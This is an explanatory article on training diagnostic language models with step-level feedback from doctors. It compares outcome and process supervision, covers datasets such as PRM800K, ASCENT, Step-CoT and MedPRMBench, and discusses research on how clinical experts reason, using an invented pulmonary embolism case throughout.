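# Step-by-step grading by doctors as a way to train diagnostic AI

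## What step-level feedback is and why a correct diagnosis is not enough

Step-level feedback is a method of training an AI system on the quality of each step in its reasoning, not only on whether its final answer is right. In diagnosis, the system is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. It receives a description of a patient and writes out a chain of reasoning that ends in a diagnosis. Doctors grade each step, and the grades guide further training. Few studies rely on doctors' grades alone. More often, another model does much of the grading, and doctors check or correct its work.

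The written chain of reasoning is usually called a reasoning trace. A step is any part of the trace that gets its own grade, and a step label is that grade, which in the simplest case is "correct" or "incorrect". The diagnostic model is the model whose reasoning the training is meant to improve.

In this kind of training, the diagnostic model writes many traces, each trace gets a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make traces like the high-scoring ones more likely. Under outcome supervision, a trace gets full reward if its final diagnosis matches the known one and none otherwise. Under process supervision, the reward depends on the step labels. Doctors could not read every trace that training produces, so developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), on the steps that people have labelled and use it to score the steps of new traces.

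Outcome supervision is easy to set up because it needs only a set of cases with known diagnoses, and nobody has to agree on what good reasoning looks like. But it ignores the many steps that come before a diagnosis in medicine.

### How a diagnosis proceeds

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle of gathering, integrating and interpreting information. A doctor starts with what the patient reports, what the examination shows and what the medical record contains. The doctor condenses these findings into a short summary of the problem, because a page of notes is hard to reason about, and uses the summary to draw up a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings. The doctor chooses tests that would separate the conditions on the list, interprets the results, and shortens or reorders the list. Sometimes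 a result prompts the doctor to ask the patient new questions. The work-up ends when the doctor is confident enough in one explanation to act on it, which is often short of certainty. The National Academies advise doctors to tell the patient how uncertain the working diagnosis is.

In an invented example, a 34-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and chest pain twelve days after knee surgery. Her record notes an allergy to iodinated contrast, the liquid injected to make blood vessels visible on a CT scan. She has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot, typically from a leg vein, that has lodged in the arteries of the lungs). The diagnostic model writes a six-step trace, and a doctor grades each step.

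| Step | What the model writes | Doctor's label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the findings | Correct | The list matches the record |
| 2 | Summarises them and adds a swollen calf | Incorrect | The record contains no swollen calf |
| 3 | Considers pulmonary embolism and nothing else | Incorrect | Other conditions could explain the symptoms |
| 4 | Orders CT angiography, a contrast scan of the lung arteries, without mentioning the allergy | Incorrect | The order leaves out a known risk |
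| 5 | Reads the clot in the scan report | Correct | The reading matches the report |
| 6 | Concludes pulmonary embolism | Correct | The diagnosis is right |

Outcome supervision gives this trace full reward. The diagnosis is right, so training makes the whole performance more likely next time, imaginary calf included.

The current US *Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism* (Creager, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how serious the three errors are. It lists recent surgery among the risk factors and names breathlessness and chest pain that sharpens with breathing as the most common symptoms, so the model's suspicion was reasonable. But many of the symptoms are non-specific, and fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for pulmonary embolism have one. A patient who has just had surgery is presumably at higher risk than most of that group.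 Even so, a model that habitually stops at this one explanation will miss pneumonias, collapsed lungs and heart problems in other patients with the same complaint.

An error as small as the invented swollen calf can change which test a patient gets next. Doctors often estimate the chance of an embolism with a points system called the Wells score. Surgery in the previous four weeks adds 1.5 points, a judgement that embolism is more likely than the alternatives adds 3, and signs of a clot in the leg add 3. If her doctor thinks embolism is the most likely explanation, the woman in the record scores 4.5, a moderate probability on the three-level version of the score. For such patients, Creager and colleagues accept a low result on the D-dimer test, a blood test for clot fragments, as enough to rule out embolism without a scan. The invented swelling raises her score to 7.5, a high probability,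 for which doctors go straight to imaging. This woman does have a clot, so her blood test would probably have come back raised and led to the same scan. In a patient without a clot, the invented finding could lead to an unnecessary dose of radiation and contrast.

Step 4 needs the most careful reading because the scan may have been the right choice. Creager and colleagues prefer CT angiography for confirming an embolism, and a contrast allergy does not always rule it out. UW Radiology's *UW Contrast Prophylaxis Quick Guide* (2026), the protocol of a university radiology department in Wisconsin, bases the response on the earlier reaction. After a mild reaction, staff switch to a different contrast agent if they know which one caused it. After a moderate one, they give steroids before the scan, and after a severe one, a radiologist weighs the alternatives. One alternative is a ventilation/perfusion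 scan, which compares air flow with blood flow in the lungs and which Creager and colleagues recommend for patients who cannot have CT angiography. The model checked none of this. If the earlier reaction had been severe, the scan could have harmed the patient before there was any diagnosis to reward.

A reasoning trace can contain a false step and still reach the correct diagnosis. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of medical reasoning traces with step labels, includes a trace that contains an invented blood test result at its fifth step, relies on it in later steps, and still ends with the correct tumour diagnosis. The error was planted by using language models to corrupt sound traces, and physicians reviewed the results, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. The evidence on frequency is more indirect. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment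 of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 21 models that found high accuracy on final diagnoses but comparatively weak differentials and handling of uncertainty. It also cites an automated evaluation on 1,453 cases, in which models often skipped critical steps.

### Origins in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two forms of supervision, using primary-school arithmetic word problems with whole-number answers. They trained one version of a language model on its own solutions, keeping only those that ended in the right number. They trained another to imitate full, human-written solutions. They counted this imitation as a process-based method because it supervises every step.

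The two versions had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for the outcome-based version and 22.3% for the process-based one. But when human annotators checked solutions that had reached the right number, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of those from the outcome-based version, against 11.4% for the other. One such solution, to a problem about face masks, included the claim that there are two days in a day. These figures are noisy, and the 19.8% ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to object to 31.7% if one was enough. The outcome-based version still made more reasoning errors when the team added a reward model to pick the best of 96 candidate solutions.

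Uesato and colleagues also had annotators compare each solution with a reference solution and mark the first major mistake, which yielded 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Despite the extra labelling, a PRM trained on these labels was only slightly better at picking solutions than a reward model trained on final answers, which is surprising. Final-answer error was 14.1% against 14.8%, and reasoning error was 3.5% against 4.4%. The gain seems to have been small because the outcome-trained reward model had also learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time.

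This could easily be peculiar to arithmetic, as Uesato and colleagues warn. In arithmetic a wrong step usually ruins the answer, so rewarding right answers indirectly rewards right steps. They expected the link between right answers and right steps to be weaker in other fields. It fails completely in the pulmonary embolism trace, where three bad steps had no effect on the diagnosis.

About six months later, a team at OpenAI got a different result on final answers. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were either ambiguous or valid without advancing the solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A PRM trained on it chose from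 many candidate solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and was right 78.2% of the time, well ahead of a reward model trained on final answers. On science and mathematics exams too recent to have been in GPT-4's training data, the PRM scored 72.9% and the model trained on final answers scored 63.8%.

The two reward models had trained on different sets of solutions, which made them hard to compare fairly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision performed better at every dataset size. They attribute the conflict with Uesato and colleagues' results to scale, arguing that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, but does better as the number of step labels grows. This is plausible because PRM800K is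 roughly eighty times the size of the earlier dataset.

The 78.2% result can't be applied directly to medicine. Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to pick the best of a batch of solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so the result shows that step labels produce a good judge, but not whether they produce a better reasoner. Their way of choosing what to label would also have worked badly for the pulmonary embolism case. To get the most from expensive labour, they mainly showed labellers convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and in the main phase of collection only 13.2% of the solutions ended correctly. A trace with the right diagnosis would rarely have reached a labeller. If one had, the labeller would have stopped at the first mistake, the swollen calf, and left the missed allergy two steps later unlabelled.

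### What changes in medicine

Lightman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how far their results would extend beyond mathematics. Three years later, *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on training models that search for evidence as they reason, reports that work on PRMs still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. It is harder to determine whether a step in clinical reasoning is correct.

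One reason is that doctors reason from incomplete facts. A differential diagnosis has to be judged by what the doctor knew at the time, whereas a line of algebra can be checked from what is on the page, whatever comes after it. If the model had listed pneumonia beside pulmonary embolism at step 3, that would have been good reasoning, even though the scan later showed a clot. A careful work-up can also end in the wrong diagnosis because the disease was rare or a test result was misleading. Outcome supervision then penalises every sound step along with the conclusion.

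Doing without human graders requires another way to judge each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that outside mathematics, it is often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) objects that labels made this way undervalue early steps that are logically sound but do not lead to the right answer. It adds that judging a medical step takes knowledge a model may not have learned in training, such as clinical guidelines.

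There is also often more than one acceptable next step. Without the invented calf finding, the woman's Wells score is 4.5. On the three-level version of the score, that is moderate, which points to a D-dimer test first. On the two-level version, anything above 4 counts as "PE likely", which a doctor could take as grounds to scan at once. Creager and colleagues print both versions in the same table. A grader who marked the model down for skipping the blood test would be enforcing a preference, and a second grader might reasonably mark the same step correct.

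There is also no answer key for the steps. The annotators in the arithmetic study had a reference solution, and the labellers for PRM800K had the final answer and could verify every line. A doctor grading step 4 has guidelines, which help but do not cover every patient and do not always agree. Until recently, two authoritative US documents disagreed on the question the allergy raises. *Management and Prevention of Hypersensitivity Reactions to Radiocontrast Media* (2025), a joint statement by American radiologists and allergists, records that the radiologists' manual recommended preventive medication for patients with an earlier contrast reaction, while a 2020 guideline on severe allergic reactions recommended against giving it routinely. Two doctors, each following a different one of those documents, could have put opposite labels on the same order for steroids before a scan.

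## Dividing a diagnosis into steps that can be graded

Before doctors can grade the steps of a diagnosis, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. The pulmonary embolism trace had six steps only because the model wrote it that way. In arithmetic, each line of working is a natural step, but a diagnosis has no obvious equivalent. How the diagnosis is divided determines which errors get their own grade and how many grades a doctor has to give.

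### Possible units

The simplest unit to grade is a sentence of the trace. Software can split text into sentences without any medical knowledge, and a grade on a single sentence shows where the error is. But one sentence can hold several claims. Suppose the model had written that embolism was likely, given the recent surgery and the swollen calf, and that it would order CT angiography. The patient did have surgery and the suspicion is reasonable, but the model invented the swollen calf and overlooked an allergy when it ordered the scan. If a doctor grades the whole sentence "incorrect", the training algorithm can't tell which parts were wrong. A long trace also contains sentences that make no claim, which a doctor still has to read.

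An inference, meaning a conclusion together with the findings that support it, is a more logical unit to grade. Grading inferences lets doctors distinguish false premises from bad deductions. A model that reports a swollen calf the patient doesn't have is working from a false premise. If it considers only embolism in a patient with surgery and breathlessness, its premises are true but its conclusion is too narrow. However, someone has to identify the inferences before they can be graded. Clinical writing leaves many premises unstated, so two doctors could easily reconstruct different inferences from the same paragraph.

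A step can be as large as a whole stage of the medical record, such as the history or the laboratory results. Doctors already divide their notes into these sections, and each one adds information, so it makes sense to ask at the end of each what a doctor should now suspect. A case has only a handful of stages, which limits the amount of grading, but several errors within one stage can share a single grade.

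Doctors could also grade actions, such as asking the patient a question or ordering a test. Actions cost money and can harm patients, and they are easy to pick out of a trace. But a model can order the right test for a bad reason, and grading actions alone would reward the model anyway. For X-rays and other images, doctors could grade each stage of the reading: deciding whether anything looks abnormal, locating it, describing its shape and judging what it probably means.

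### Stages of the medical record

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out the record-stage format in detail in *ASCENT*. They started from MedQA-USMLE, a set of US medical licensing exam-style questions, most of which describe a patient in a short vignette. They split each vignette into the sections of an electronic medical record: chief complaint, present illness, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging results, and a final category for everything else, such as heart tracings and biopsies.

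Formally, a case is a sequence of steps, C = [s₀, s₁, …, sₙ]. Each step sₜ has three parts: the findings fₜ that are new at that stage, the impression iₜ (the disorders or body systems that a doctor should now suspect) and the reason rₜ for that impression. The chief complaint, s₀, has findings only, because a few words about symptoms are too little to diagnose from. Every later stage becomes a separate problem, in which the model receives

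Xₜ = [(f₀, i₀, r₀), …, (fₜ₋₁, iₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁), fₜ]

and has to produce iₜ, or iₜ and rₜ together. In other words, the model sees the reference findings, impressions and reasons for all earlier stages, plus the new findings, and nothing from later on.

One worked example is a 29-year-old woman with extreme fatigue and joint pain. At the present-illness stage, the impression is "autoimmune diseases", which is about as much as her age, sex and symptoms support. Laboratory results then show antibodies typical of lupus, a syphilis test that is probably a false positive, and a slow result on one clotting test, so the impression narrows to antiphospholipid syndrome, an autoimmune disorder that causes blood clots. A model that named the syndrome at the earlier stage would be right about the patient but would have no grounds for it yet. In ASCENT, GPT-4.1 grades each impression by comparing it with the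 reference, and this one would count as "overly specific". The other grades are "overly broad", "correct match" and one for unrelated answers. If new findings are too weak to change the impression, the reference keeps the old one and records that as the reason.

Every problem supplies the reference impressions for earlier stages, so a mistake about the history doesn't lower the grade for the laboratory results. This makes each grade easier to interpret, but the task is also easier than real diagnosis, where a model would have to build on its own earlier mistakes.

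After filtering, Choi and colleagues had 1,238 exam questions, and doctors and language models together wrote the references for them. Four board-certified physicians annotated 680 of the questions, starting from drafts by a small Llama model, and another physician and a medical student reviewed the results. For the other 558, the larger model DeepSeek-R1 wrote the drafts, and the same physician and student revised them. A third reviewer checked the formatting of all the cases. Splitting the finished cases by stage produced 3,078 problems, about two and a half per case, with 2,773 for training and 305 for testing.

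The doctors made major edits to 97.7% of the drafts from the Llama model, compared with 17.5% of those from DeepSeek-R1. Choi and colleagues count an edit as major if the final text scores below 0.85 on similarity to the draft. Reviewers left 57.1% of the DeepSeek-R1 drafts unchanged, so about a quarter of all the cases consist of text that a doctor approved but no doctor wrote. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek-R1 being the stronger model, which is probably most of the explanation. But different doctors reviewed the two sets of drafts, and a reviewer may be more likely to leave a fluent draft unchanged than a clumsy one.

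Early-stage impressions may also reflect hindsight, because DeepSeek-R1 drafted each case from the whole exam question and a finished chain of reasoning about it. Reviewers had to catch any impression that drew on findings from a later stage. Choi and colleagues leave a full study of agreement between annotators to future work and acknowledge that whether an impression is specific enough can be a matter of opinion. Still, the format seems workable for training, since models fine-tuned on ASCENT named the right disorders more precisely at each stage.

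### Actions

ASCENT's vignettes set the order in which information arrives, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to decide what to find out next. *EvoClinician* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades those decisions. Its simulator hides a complete case file, taken from one of 915 published case reports, and gives the diagnostic model only a brief opening description. At each turn, the model can ask the patient a question, order an examination or test, or submit a diagnosis. Other language models play the patient and supply the test results.

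When the session is over, another language model reads the transcript and gives each action one of four labels: high-yield, low-yield, inefficient or critical error. No doctor is involved in the labelling. The grader considers how much the action reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis, given what was known at the time, and whether a cheaper action would have done the same. He and colleagues express the trade-off as

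ηₜ = [H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁)] / [c(aₜ) + ε]

where bₜ is the probability assigned to each possible diagnosis before the action, H is entropy (a measure of how spread out those probabilities are), c(aₜ) is the cost of the action, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. An action is high-yield if both its clinical value and its value for money are above set thresholds. It is inefficient if it was useful but too expensive, and low-yield if it fits neither description. Unsafe actions, and those that push the diagnosis badly off course, count as critical errors. The formula is only a way of thinking about the labels. In practice the grader estimates all of this by reading the transcript.

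The grades change the diagnostic model's written instructions and its store of past examples but not its weights, so this isn't training in the sense of the previous section. The results still give some evidence that grading individual actions helps. With Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, the full system averaged 59.8 out of 100 for diagnosis, as scored by a language model. With feedback on the whole transcript instead of each action, the average fell to 54.6 and the cost of tests and questions rose by about a tenth. When the grader ignored cost, the diagnostic score hardly changed (58.6), but costs rose by 18%, apparently because a model that gets credit only for useful information orders more tests to obtain it.

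One case shows how grading can go wrong. A 36-year-old woman had suffered from dizziness, blurred vision and vomiting on and off for 18 years. The model ordered a neurological examination, which is about the first thing a doctor would do for her. The case file didn't contain one, so the simulator returned "not available", and the grader marked the order inefficient because the examination was not in the record. He and colleagues had told the grader to avoid hindsight, but it still judged the order by a file that the model could not see. The system then added an instruction to stop requesting examinations that are not recorded, which helps in the simulator but would be bad advice in a clinic. A doctor grading the same transcript should have marked the order as sensible.

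### The embolism case divided two ways

The table below shows new grades for the pulmonary embolism trace, by record stage and by action. The reference impression for the early stages is assumed to list embolism, pneumonia and a collapsed lung.

| Part of the trace | Original label | By record stage | By action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the findings | Correct | No grade, because the findings are supplied | No grade |
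| Adds a swollen calf | Incorrect | Incorrect, but only if someone grades the reason | No grade |
| Considers embolism and nothing else | Incorrect | Partly correct: one condition named, two missing | No grade |
| Orders CT angiography without mentioning the allergy | Incorrect | No grade | Critical error |
| Reads the clot in the scan report | Correct | Correct | No grade |
| Concludes pulmonary embolism | Correct | Shares the grade above | High-yield |

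The record stages leave the most dangerous error ungraded. One stage ends with the doctor's suspicions and the next begins with the scan report, so the scan order belongs to neither, and a model could ignore the allergy every time without losing a mark. ASCENT's main score would also miss the error about the calf, because it covers only impressions, and embolism is a good impression with or without a swollen calf.

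Grading by action covers the scan order but leaves almost everything else ungraded, because the trace contains only two actions. Graders could disagree even about the order, since one impressed by the result might call the scan high-yield for finding the clot. The model should have asked what happened the last time the woman had contrast, but it never did, so there is no question to label.

A sensible compromise would be to grade the impression and its reason at each stage of the record, and to grade every test order separately. For this trace, that adds one grade and covers all three errors.

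### Stages of reading an image

Diagnosis from an image needs a different division because all the information is available at once. *Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) divides the reading of a chest X-ray into seven multiple-choice questions. Its supplement lists the questions and their answer options.

| Step | What the question asks | Examples of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is any part of the lungs abnormally light or dark? | None, increased opacity |
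| 2 | How is the abnormality distributed? | Focal, diffuse |
| 3 | What is the main pattern? | Nodule, consolidation |
| 4 | Where is it? | Lower lobes, pleura |
| 5 | Does it have clear edges or internal features? | Spiculated, scarring |
| 6 | Does it affect nearby structures? | Pneumothorax, no effect |
| 7 | What is the most likely diagnosis? | Pneumonia, normal |

Clinical experts designed the questions, but DeepSeek-R1 answered them, using radiologists' existing reports on 10,068 X-rays. For each question, it chose an answer and wrote a short justification. One board-certified physician then reviewed the labels, about 70,000 in total. Fan and colleagues don't report how many the physician changed.

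Fixed questions make grading simple, since an answer either matches the label or doesn't, but every case has to follow the same sequence. If the answer to the first question is "no abnormality", the next five become "not applicable". About two-thirds of the X-rays are normal, so most chains contain little reasoning to supervise. An enlarged heart with clear lungs fits the sequence badly. The first answer should be "no abnormality", which makes the next five "not applicable", yet an enlarged heart is one of the nine possible diagnoses. Pulmonary embolism is not on the list.

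Fan and colleagues also had clinicians answer the questions for 200 random cases. On six of the seven steps, the clinicians matched the labels only 66% to 73% of the time. A model trained on the dataset did better on all six, which Fan and colleagues count in its favour. But the model, unlike the clinicians, had learned from labels of this kind. The clinicians' disagreement also calls the labels into question, since some may depend on things the radiologist knew that a single image doesn't show.

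### Whether experts think in steps

All of these formats depend on the assumption that good diagnosis comes in steps, which research on medical expertise gives some reason to doubt. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) reviews four decades of this work. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors to think aloud while they worked through cases. The doctors formed a few hypotheses early on and then gathered information to test them. Medical students turned out to work the same way, so this process did not distinguish the experts, who just had better hypotheses. Performance on one case also did not predict performance on another, even within the same specialty, which is hard to reconcile with a general skill of reasoning well.

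Much of the experts' advantage seems to come from recognising patterns. Radiologists could detect abnormalities with around 70% accuracy after seeing an image for a fifth of a second, which is too short a time to work through seven questions. Recognition can also depend on things that nobody would write down as a step. In one experiment, a patient's resemblance to an earlier patient influenced the diagnosis even when the similarity was medically irrelevant, such as a shared occupation.

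A common explanation is that experienced doctors store diseases as illness scripts. A script links the circumstances in which a disease arises, the disease process and the resulting signs and symptoms. For pulmonary embolism, it would link recent surgery, a clot in the lungs and sudden breathlessness. A doctor who has this script may think of embolism as soon as a breathless patient mentions her recent knee operation. *Diagnostic Reasoning by Expert Clinicians* compares doctors whom their peers regard as experts with other doctors, and finds that the experts were better at searching for and selecting scripts but did not differ significantly on the other elements of diagnostic reasoning.

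Scripts also shorten what experts write. Schmidt and Mamede describe a patient with an infected heart valve and sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Students explained the case step by step, from contaminated syringes to the symptoms. Experts wrote "sepsis" and left out most of the steps. Psychologists call this encapsulation, because one concept stands in for many smaller ones. In *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000) found that the share of such concepts in doctors' explanations rose with expertise, even for cases outside their specialty.

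A related finding, the intermediate effect, is less secure. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, found that people at intermediate levels of training remembered more of a case than novices or experts, though the effect disappeared when they had less time to study the case. *A failure to reproduce the intermediate effect in clinical case recall* (1998) reported a close replication with students and internists, in which diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise as expected but the intermediate effect did not appear. The argument for encapsulation doesn't depend on this effect. If experts do compress their reasoning, a long, explicit trace looks more like the work of a good student, and doctors who reward thoroughness could train a model to write like a student.

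Medical schools have had a similar problem with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, in which candidates move between stations where they deal with a simulated patient or a practical task, often while an examiner ticks items off a checklist. Checklists can reward expertise, at least among residents, although it became close to doctrine that experts lose marks for questions they rightly skip. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) is the best-known support for that view, but its evidence came mainly from two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh later tested the claim on 27 stations with internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Only one station showed examiners' overall ratings rising with training while checklist scores stayed flat. At 13 stations, both rose equally. The original result may therefore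 reflect the nature of psychiatry more than a general flaw in checklists.

The main reply is that a doctor can check a step whether or not an expert would have thought of it. For example, a doctor can look in the woman's record to see whether it mentions a swollen calf. In Schmidt and Mamede's account, experts themselves use fast recognition to suggest a diagnosis and slower, deliberate reasoning to verify it. A written trace could help verify a diagnosis even if it is a poor record of the recognition that suggested it.

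Some evidence suggests that experts can work in the formats that grading requires. Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003), in *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, presented cases in four successive parts (history, examination, laboratory data and additional findings), much as ASCENT does. Experts differed from the others mainly in speed and accuracy, not in which parts they concentrated on. Experts can also spell out more when asked. When Wimmers, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Inducing Expertise Shifts in Clinical Case*, told participants to elaborate on a case, only the experts' recall changed. However, they suspect that such effects appear only when something disrupts a doctor's normal way of processing a case. Doctors may therefore write sound reasons for a dataset that differ from the ones they would have used at the bedside.

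It is unclear whether practicing diagnosis in stages makes people better at it. Teachers often reveal a case to students gradually and ask for hypotheses at each stage. According to Schmidt and Mamede, two studies found that this had no effect on diagnostic accuracy compared with a control group, and a third found a slight advantage over having students explain cases to themselves. They conclude that teaching knowledge about diseases works better than teaching a reasoning process. Their conclusion is not necessarily evidence against step labels, because many of the errors doctors would mark are errors of knowledge.

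The reply works well for wrong steps but less well for missing ones. A doctor can mark the step about the swollen calf incorrect without any theory of how experts think. But the doctor can't mark a trace down for an omission without a view of what it should have contained, and experts themselves leave out a great deal. Exam designers have dealt with this partly by changing the unit they score. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, describes a move from long lists of equal items towards key features and larger chunks, which can carry different weights. For the embolism trace, that would mean requiring an allergy check before any contrast scan but letting the model skip the written summary if it doesn't need one.

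## Grading each step: labels, error types and rubrics

Once a diagnosis is divided into steps, doctors still need a way to grade each one. The labels in the pulmonary embolism trace seemed obvious because the errors were obvious. When dozens of doctors grade thousands of traces, they will label similar steps differently unless they start with a written guide that covers the difficult questions.

### Rules for labelling a step

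The simplest guide, from Zheng and colleagues' MedPRMBench, gives every step a plus or a minus, even if the step is partly true. In one example, a step rules out the antibiotic cephalexin for a woman with a urinary infection because she is allergic to penicillin, a related drug. A few people with the allergy do react to related drugs, but the claim is too sweeping, so the step gets a minus.

If a third label covers both "uncertain" and "partly true", nobody can tell afterwards whether the step was half right or the doctor didn't know enough to judge it. A partly true step is usually two steps and is best split. Step 2 of the embolism trace, for example, would become a sound summary and an invented detail about the calf. A "can't judge" label is still useful, because developers can leave an unjudged step out of training but can't tell when a doctor has guessed.

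Middle grades are also hard to teach to a model. In *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation*, Schaye, DiTullio and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reproduce human grades of 0, 1 or 2 on admission notes by trainee doctors. The human raters agreed well, with intraclass correlations between 0.77 and 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). At New York University, the best model could identify the top and bottom grades for differential diagnosis but not the middle one. For the explanation of reasoning, it couldn't reliably identify either of the lower two grades, so the team merged them. The models had at most 345 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

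A step that follows validly from an earlier mistake is harder to grade. Suppose that after inventing the swollen calf, the model had calculated a Wells score of 7.5 and concluded that the woman should go straight to imaging. The arithmetic and the use of the guideline would be correct, but her real score is 4.5. Marking the step correct would reward a false statement about the patient, while marking it incorrect would penalise the same mistake twice and teach the model that a valid inference was invalid.

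Zheng and colleagues chose the stricter option when they built their dataset. They used software to compare each corrupted trace with the sound original, and counted every step with changed wording as wrong until physicians reviewed it. Their printed examples are less consistent. In one, a step contains the false claim that a man's tremor persists when he sits or lies down. That step and the next are marked as errors, but the resulting diagnosis of Parkinson's disease is not.

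A workable rule is to mark a step correct if it would still be justified without the false finding. Otherwise, the grader marks it incorrect and records which earlier step the error came from. Developers can then decide whether to count the error once or twice.

Graders in the mathematics studies avoided carried-over errors by stopping at the first mistake. This works poorly in medicine, because a later error, like the missed allergy, may be unrelated to the first. Zheng and colleagues therefore label every step. Their corrupted traces average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong, and the first error comes at step 3.2 on average. A grader who stopped there would leave about two-thirds of a typical trace ungraded and miss roughly two of its three errors. Zheng and colleagues planted these errors, so real traces could look quite different.

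Two labels also treat the invented calf and the overlooked allergy as equally bad. A severity grade can separate them, but it has to measure the right thing. In MedPRMBench, severity comes from a formula:

severity = 0.35 × (share of steps affected) + 0.35 × (safety weight of the targeted step) + 0.30 × (weight of the error type)

The safety weight runs from 0.1 for a minor step to 1.0 for a critical one. A separate rule uses the share of steps affected and the importance of the targeted step to grade each trace as minor, moderate, major or critical. No doctor rated the likely harm, and Zheng and colleagues warn against reading the grades as doctors' ratings. The grades also barely separate the traces, since 97.3% of the 6,500 corrupted test traces are major or critical. Oddly, for a given type of error, the formula scores a ten-step trace with a single critical error the same as a trace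 in which every step is affected but the targeted step is minor.

For training, it would be more useful to have a doctor estimate the harm from each wrong step. The estimate should cover all similar patients, because the patient in this case may have escaped harm by chance.

When a model omits a necessary step, Zheng and colleagues mark the error on the step that goes ahead without it. In one of their examples, which is close to the running case, a woman with suspected pulmonary embolism needs CT angiography. She has no known allergies and last had her kidney function tested three months ago. In the sound version, the model requests a new kidney test and checks for earlier reactions to contrast. In the corrupted version, it labels contrast safe and orders the scan, and they mark that step as the error.

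This works as long as the trace contains a step that depends on the missing check. If the diagnostic model never orders a test that the patient needs, there may be no step to mark. Even when there is one, omissions seem hard for a model to learn to detect. A PRM trained on the dataset caught 97.5% of steps with numerical errors but only 53.4% of those with a skipped prerequisite.

### Types of error

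A label marks a step as wrong, and an error type describes the kind of mistake. Zheng and colleagues use 14 error types in three groups, adapted from a mathematics benchmark. Most of the types are named after the quality the step lacks, which is confusing at first.

| Group | Type | What is wrong with the step |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | It adds a test or argument that can't change the decision |
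| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | It uses its conclusion as evidence |
| Soundness | Evidence-based soundness | It contradicts current medical evidence |
| Soundness | Step consistency | It contradicts another step |
| Soundness | Contextual applicability | It applies knowledge that doesn't fit this patient or setting |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | It confidently contradicts the case description |
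| Soundness | Safety awareness | It overlooks a serious danger |
| Soundness | Information grounding compliance | It relies on an invented finding |
| Soundness | Trajectory reasoning | It gets the timing or order of events wrong |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | It skips a check that has to come first |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | It follows a false or irrelevant clue |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | It dismisses reasonable alternatives |
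| Sensitivity | Quantitative correctness | It contains a wrong number, unit or dose |
| Sensitivity | Differential diagnosis coverage | It considers too few conditions |

The embolism case can illustrate the error types that matter most clinically. The swollen calf is an invented finding, and considering only embolism is a narrow differential. Ordering a contrast scan without asking about the earlier reaction skips a prerequisite. The model would miss a safety check if it attributed the woman's breathlessness to anxiety and sent her home before anyone had ruled out a clot. It would ignore the patient's context if it used a low D-dimer result to rule out embolism in someone with a high Wells score, because that use of the test is meant for lower-risk patients.

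These categories overlap a good deal. Zheng and colleagues list prescribing amoxicillin despite a recorded penicillin allergy as a failure of evidence, and prescribing a drug without checking for allergies as a skipped prerequisite. Their definition of safety awareness also mentions allergies. It helps that a step can have more than one type, but two doctors could still agree on what is wrong with a step and label it differently. Error types are probably more useful for finding patterns in a model's mistakes than for training it directly.

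The simplicity group differs because a redundant step can still be true. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an abdominal MRI for a patient with obvious appendicitis. In PRM800K, a valid step that achieved nothing would have been labeled neutral, but here it gets the same minus as an invented blood test. That seems reasonable for an unnecessary test, which costs money and delays surgery, but harsh for an unnecessary sentence.

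MedPRMBench set the frequency of each error type by design. A language model selected the types that suited each case, a sampling rule picked one to three of them, and another model inserted the errors. The rule's target proportions included 12% for errors of evidence and 10% for narrow differentials. This method guarantees examples of rare but dangerous mistakes, but it doesn't show which mistakes diagnostic models make unprompted. Some of the inserted errors also seem unlikely from a current model. For example, one trace converts a 3.5 mm jaw lesion to 3.5 cm and therefore picks the wrong tumour.

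### Scales with described grades

Medical educators were grading written reasoning long before AI models produced reasoning traces. One of their methods is the behaviourally anchored scale, which ties each grade to something the rater can observe. Schaye, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, built such a scale for trainee doctors' admission notes. The scale, Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), has four parts and a maximum score of 10 points.

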